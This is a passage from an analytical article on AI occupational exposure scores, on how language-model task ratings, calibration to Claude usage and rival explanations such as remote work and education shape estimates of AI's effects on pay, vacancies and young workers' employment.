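Henseke and colleagues followed much of this approach for annotators. They combined nine models' ratings of 44 work activities with importance ratings from 5,784 British workers surveyed in 2023–24. They weighted the activities by each worker's own answers, so two people in the same occupation could have different scores. Because the models disagreed so much about levels of exposure, the researchers used each worker's or occupation's rank instead.

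The 44 activities account for about a third of working hours. To test whether the missing time mattered, the researchers checked how well the scores identified workers who said they used AI. A randomly chosen user had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-user about 72% of the time. This fell to 66% when they treated all the missing time as unexposed, and to 52%, barely better than chance, when they treated it all as exposed. The missing time is probably a mixture of exposed and unexposed work, as the original calculation assumes.

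For pay, they used data on 279,709 employees in 89 occupational groups from 2017 to early 2026. They compared occupations separated by the interquartile range of exposure, roughly the distance between the 29th and 81st percentiles. Relative to 2022, pay in the more exposed occupations was about 2% lower from 2023 onward. All nine models gave estimates between 1.8% and 2.2%, and differences between models accounted for only about 5% of the combined variance, so the choice of model hardly matters here. However, this result isn't good evidence that AI lowered pay, because the gap had been narrowing since before ChatGPT's release.

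The results for online job vacancies were much less stable. The researchers compared occupations within local areas, using more than a million combinations of occupation, area and quarter. After 2022, new vacancies fell by about 13% in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, and the direction was the same for all nine models. The researchers then allowed for separate changes over time in occupations suited to working from home.

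| Estimate after 2022 | Average of nine models (log points) | Direction across models | Share of variance from differences between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −0.020 | All nine negative | 5% |
| New vacancies | −0.137 | All nine negative | 92% |
| New vacancies, allowing for remote work | +0.094 | Seven positive, two slightly negative | 98% |

With the remote-work control, the average estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but seven of the models gave significant positive results on their own, the largest being +0.167. A researcher who used only one of those models could have published a precise finding that exposed occupations gained vacancies.

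The attenuation formula helps explain why the control made such a difference. Exposure and suitability for remote work correlate at 0.82, so the control removed most of what the models agreed on. As a rough illustration, a single model's reliability of 0.75 would fall to 0.24 after such a control, while the nine-model average's 0.96 would fall to 0.88. These reliabilities are for combinations of activity and occupation, so the figures for whole occupations may differ. Attenuation alone can't turn a negative coefficient positive, so the change of sign more likely reflects an overlap between AI exposure and remote work, or non-classical error in the scores.

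Henseke and colleagues recognize that shared bias could affect their comparison with reported AI use. Public discussion might lead models to overrate AI's usefulness for problem-solving and workers to describe their problem-solving software as AI. The scores would then predict workers' answers partly because both reflect the same publicity. Pay and vacancy records avoid this problem because they don't depend on what workers regard as AI.

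### Application to counts of exposed US workers

Mouchel and colleagues weighted tasks by Bouquet and Sheffi's shares. They compared a simple average of their seven models' scores with a weighted average calibrated to people's use of Claude.

With the simple average, adding context cut the number of workers in occupations above 0.5 from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. Calibration lowered the counts to 49.9 million without context and 30.1 million with it. Together, the two choices more than halved the count, although the labeling rules and the seven models stayed the same.

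Calibration mainly favored strict models, which were not necessarily the most accurate. Only 7.6% of the tasks had any recorded use of Claude, so models that gave low scores fit best. The most conservative model received 51% of the weight and two others received none. The usage measure also counts a task only if its score in the 2023 data was at least 0.5, so any task wrongly scored as unexposed in that data appears to have no use. Calibration can therefore carry old labeling errors into the new index.

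Giving credit for tasks that would need additional software or image capabilities affects the new index as well as the 2023 scores. The table shows how many millions of US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. Both new versions include context.

| Credit for these tasks | 2023 scores | New index, simple average | New index, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| One quarter | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
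| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Three quarters | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Both new versions count more exposed workers than the 2023 scores when these tasks receive no credit, and fewer when they receive full credit. The same data can therefore support a claim that exposure has risen since 2023 or a claim that it has fallen. The ranking of occupations is steadier, with a correlation of 0.92 between the calibrated index and the 2023 scores at half credit. But the correlation drops to 0.54 with no credit, so using ranks only partly solves the problem.

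The choices also affect which workers a policy would reach. At half credit, 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers are in occupations that score above 0.5 on the 2023 scores, compared with 0.5% on the calibrated index. For the highest-paid fifth, the share is 34.2% on the 2023 scores and 38.4% on the calibrated index. A retraining program that used the calibrated index and this threshold would exclude almost all of the lowest-paid workers. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the uncalibrated version for measuring what AI can do, because Claude's users are concentrated in computing and other knowledge work.

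## Comparing exposure scores with what happened to employment

A forecaster can't work out how many workers will lose their jobs just from knowing that 30 million or 69 million are in exposed occupations. Job losses also depend on how much of the exposed work people hand to AI, how much time it saves, whether employers cut their prices, and how much more customers then buy. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that technology can create new tasks and occupations.

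A simple model shows how much these assumptions matter:

$$\frac{L_1}{L_0}=(1-EAS)^{1-\varepsilon}$$

Here $L_1/L_0$ is employment after AI divided by employment before it. $E$ is the exposed share of working time, $A$ is the share of exposed work for which people use AI, and $S$ is the proportion of time it saves them. The elasticity $\varepsilon$ is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price. The model assumes that labor is the only cost, wages stay the same and employers pass on all their savings through lower prices. The table starts with invented values of 60% for $E$, 50% for $A$ and $S$, and 0.5 for $\varepsilon$, then changes one assumption at a time.

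| Assumption changed | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| None | −7.8% |
| Corrected task ratings lower exposure to 50% | −6.5% |
| Workers use AI for only 20% of exposed work | −3.0% |
| AI saves 80% of the time instead of 50% | −12.8% |
| Employers keep the savings and prices don't fall | −15.0% |
| Elasticity is 1.5 | +8.5% |

In this example, correcting the task ratings matters less than any of the other changes. An exposed occupation can even gain jobs if demand responds strongly enough.

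### Conditions for a fair test

A fair test needs an exposure score created before the employment changes it is compared with. Felten and colleagues published their ability-based index in 2021, so employment after ChatGPT can't have influenced it. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) uses that index to study the returns to schooling and experience, and combines occupations using 2018 employment weights for the same reason. Scores from language models trained after those employment changes began could have been influenced by them.

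The forecaster also has to choose the outcome and the date in advance, because headcount, hiring, unemployment and pay can move in different directions. Someone who tests 20 combinations of outcome and age group will find, on average, one result that is significant at the 5% level even if AI has no effect.

An exposure score must predict changes in employment better than rival explanations do. Exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, which differ from manual jobs in education, remote work and pandemic hiring. If a simple measure of desk work predicts those changes equally well, the exposure score's success is weak evidence that AI affected employment.

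### Total employment

Exposure scores have not so far predicted a clear fall in total employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms present in the data throughout the period. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% at these firms overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations with the highest exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues.

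*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025; revised November 2026) uses the Current Population Survey to compare occupations with similar workforces whose exposure to AI had risen by different amounts. Three language models produced the exposure scores by rating O*NET tasks against four stages of AI, from machine learning before ChatGPT to AI agents. From early 2023 to early 2026, each standard deviation of increased exposure, or about 12 points out of 100, was associated with 1.9% lower employment growth. The 95% interval, about −4.7% to +1.0%, includes zero, but a modest decline is still possible.

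An earlier version of the study reached a different conclusion. It associated a 10-point increase in exposure with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points by early 2025, according to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund et al., 2026). The score, period and method have all changed since then, which is a good reason to settle on them before looking at the outcome.

Industry data are also inconclusive. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares 72 US industries up to the first quarter of 2026, counting jobs at workplaces that were open before ChatGPT's release. Each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with an extra job loss of 1.1 percentage points (standard error 1.9). According to the paper, slow adoption and no effect would look the same in payroll data at this stage.

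*Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) finds that employment in Europe grew faster in the more exposed of nine broad occupational groups. Exposed groups did relatively worse in countries and years with more AI hiring, but this difference is not statistically reliable.

### Young workers

The evidence of an effect is much stronger for workers starting their careers. In the ADP data, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

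This result comes closer than most to passing a test specified in advance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the gap in August 2025, using existing exposure scores, and it has since widened from 15% to 19% on the same measure. However, their headline measure no longer adjusts for changes at each firm, and they say the adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to how they process the data.

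Dominski and colleagues also find a decline, using a nationally representative survey. The number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each additional standard deviation of exposure. The same comparison for years before ChatGPT gave −0.7%, with a standard error of 2.1. However, the 8% depends on data from the first half of 2026, since comparisons ending in 2025 give only 3% to 5%.

Office and administrative support occupations account for 42% of the estimated decline, and customer service representatives alone account for about a quarter. Computer and mathematical occupations account for only 2%, although their exposure rose most. The decline is clearest among young people without a degree, at almost 10%. The estimate for young graduates is −2.9%, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

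Employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing more of them. Both studies find this. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Dallas Fed analysis (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), finds it too. A forecast that correctly predicted lower youth employment would therefore still have been wrong if it had also predicted layoffs.

There is little sign of an effect on pay so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no adjustment in base pay. In Dominski and colleagues' data, average hourly earnings rose by about 2% per standard deviation of increased exposure, but the rise disappears when they compare workers with similar characteristics. The average rose because the workforce in exposed occupations had become older and better educated by 2026.

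### Education, remote work and interest rates

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by adding controls. The table compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Control | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
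| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Working from home | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

Education is the most serious challenge to this finding. Controlling for it cuts the estimate by half or more, and neither remaining figure is significant at the 5% level. The control could be removing a separate decline in demand for young graduates. It could also be removing part of AI's own effect, because AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college. Dominski and colleagues also control for education and still find an 8% decline, so I wouldn't dismiss the decline as only an education effect.

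Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work has reduced the junior share of hiring, since it can make beginners harder to supervise and train. They use data on 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When AI exposure and suitability for remote work are considered separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in either predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When both are in the same regression, the remote-work effect remains, while the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

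The two measures have a rank correlation of 0.77, so separating them is difficult. But Lambert and Schindler find that firms and regions that advertised more remote jobs in 2021–22 later hired relatively fewer juniors. That is good evidence that remote work matters, though it doesn't rule out an additional effect of AI. Their data also end in 2025, before the largest declines in Dominski and colleagues' survey data. Dominski and colleagues find that controlling for the level of remote work, as well as its change, reduces their estimate by up to about half.

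Timing also complicates the comparison. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly unemployment insurance records for 22 broad occupational groups. In these records, unemployment risk in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and then leveled off. After the researchers allow exposed jobs to respond differently to interest rates, exposure has no significant additional effect after the release.

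Unemployment insurance records are a poor way to detect a fall in hiring, because people who have never had a job usually can't claim benefits. Frank and colleagues' finding is therefore stronger evidence against mass layoffs than against a drop in entry-level openings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also note that the gap for young workers kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

The choice of starting year can also produce a decline. Exposed occupations gained employment in 2020 and 2021, when office staff could work from home. When Ogut and Yin leave out those years, their negative employment coefficient becomes 0.042, with a standard error of 0.114.

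### Scores that mostly measure cognitive work

These rival explanations are hard to rule out because exposure scores may largely measure how cognitive a job is. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) compares three scores across 773 occupations: Felten and colleagues' index, Eloundou and colleagues' GPT-4 scores, and Webb's score, which uses the overlap between the text of AI patents and descriptions of jobs.

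| Correlation with | Felten and colleagues | Eloundou and colleagues | Webb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability index | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Manual ability index | −0.91 | −0.83 | Not reported in the abstract |
| Felten and colleagues' index | 1 | 0.86 | 0.03 |

Occupations with higher scores from Felten or Eloundou and colleagues pay more, but when Rai controls for cognitive content, the relationship between scores and wages turns negative for both. Controlling for how routine the work is makes little difference. The modest relationship between Webb's scores and wages doesn't reverse.

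Controlling for cognitive content removes some real exposure from the scores, because language models mainly do cognitive work and a good exposure score should correlate with it. A correlation of 0.85 leaves only 28% of the variation in Felten and colleagues' index unexplained by cognitive content, and rating errors make up a larger share of that remainder than of the full index. Webb's result also doesn't show that patents measure AI exposure better, since random numbers would be unrelated to cognitive content too. Rai acknowledges that the validity of Webb's score is untested.

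Rai's result still shows how a score can predict employment for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose higher interest rates reduce employment growth by 2 percentage points for each standard deviation of cognitive content, and AI has no effect. A score with a correlation of 0.85 with cognitive content will then predict employment growth 1.7 points lower for each standard deviation of the score. The forecast would look successful, but it would fail once interest rates stopped having this effect.

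Some evidence suggests that the scores contain more than this. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) studies only cognitive occupations, 364 in total, and finds that each additional standard deviation of Claude use was associated with a 2.6% larger fall in employment from 2022 to 2025. Claude use and the scores from Eloundou and colleagues identify nearly the same occupations, so the paper can't separate the two. It also warns that changes in employment can affect AI use. Henseke and colleagues find that their index partly reflects digital work in general but still helps predict reported AI use after they account for other digital tools.

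### Scores based on AI use

Measuring what people actually do with AI introduces another problem. Yin and Ogut (2026) show in *Who Uses AI?* that the results depend on who uses the platform. They ran the same employment regression with ten measures based on conversations with Claude or Microsoft's Copilot, using 13.1 million yearly records of individual workers from the American Community Survey for 2015 to 2024.

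Across ten exposure measures that differed only in the source of their conversations, the employment coefficient varied by a factor of 1.9. The smallest estimate, which used the December 2024 data from Claude's consumer service, associated a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure with a 0.12 percentage point fall in employment. The largest, which used the February 2026 data from the same service, was a fall of 0.22 points. Some measures cover fewer occupations than others, which may explain part of the variation.

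Yin and Ogut also combined conversation shares with Eloundou and colleagues' task scores. The employment estimates were negative when they used consumer conversations and positive when they used conversations from business customers accessing Claude through its API. None of the positive estimates was statistically significant, which makes the change of sign less meaningful.

Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer Claude conversations but only 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation accounts for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of employment. Yin and Ogut correct for this mismatch by dividing each occupation's score by the ratio of its conversation share to its employment share, which is about 9.5 for computer occupations as a group.

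| Measure | Original estimate | After reweighting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude use combined with task scores | −0.139 | −0.010 | 93% |
| Copilot | −0.191 | −0.110 | 42% |

The estimates are in percentage points of employment per standard deviation. If programmers use Claude heavily because it is good at programming, the correction removes real exposure along with the imbalance, so the reductions of 42% to 93% don't measure how much of AI's apparent effect was false. The reweighted Claude estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.045. Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted figures as the ends of a range, which requires an assumption about how users choose tasks within each occupation. Six of their ten measures also show different employment trends before 2022, so neither end is a reliable estimate of AI's effect.

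Usage measures still depend on O*NET's task list. Software assigns each Claude conversation to the O*NET task statement closest in meaning. If a bookkeeper asks for help wording a reminder to a customer and no bookkeeping task fits, the conversation may count towards an editor's task. Yin and Ogut cite research in which more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were matched to "Edit written materials or documents", although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations with that task. Collecting more conversations wouldn't correct this, because the software would keep assigning them to the same statements.

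### Failures that better task ratings could fix

Better ratings could correct outdated task lists and wrong estimates of working time. They could also help explain the difference between age groups. Separate ratings by experience would show whether beginners spend more of the week on exposed work than experienced colleagues do, but O*NET would need larger samples to publish them.

Changing the usual task weights would probably help less, because Dominski and colleagues get nearly identical scores whether they weight tasks equally, by importance or by frequency. Weights based on working time could still change the scores.

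Exposure labels need updating as AI changes, even if the task ratings are perfect. In Dominski and colleagues' scores, average exposure for the same tasks rises from 27 points with early chatbots to 45 with agents, and the share of tasks scoring at least 50 rises from 8% to 41%. If a forecaster used the chatbot labels for 2026, the error would come from outdated assumptions about AI rather than from the job data.

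Adoption has to be measured separately from exposure. Across 141 occupations, the share of workers who report using generative AI ranges from 5% to 87%. Eloundou and colleagues' scores explain 54% of that variation, which is fairly good for scores that predate the survey. But use doesn't necessarily change pay or employment. Frank and colleagues cite Danish research that found nearly universal chatbot use in workplaces that supported it, but no measurable effect on earnings.

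O*NET has no information on prices or customer demand, and better ratings can't separate AI's effect on employment from the effects of remote work or interest rates. More accurate ratings might even make these effects harder to separate, if they distinguished office jobs from manual ones more sharply.

Finding out why a forecast failed requires checking the steps between the task list and employment. Suppose a forecast predicted fewer bookkeeping clerks. Time records confirm the task ratings, trials confirm that AI halves the time for reconciling accounts, and most clerks use it, but employers keep the same number of clerks because customers now want monthly accounts instead of annual ones. The forecast failed because it didn't account for the increase in demand, and another survey of bookkeeping tasks wouldn't have improved it.
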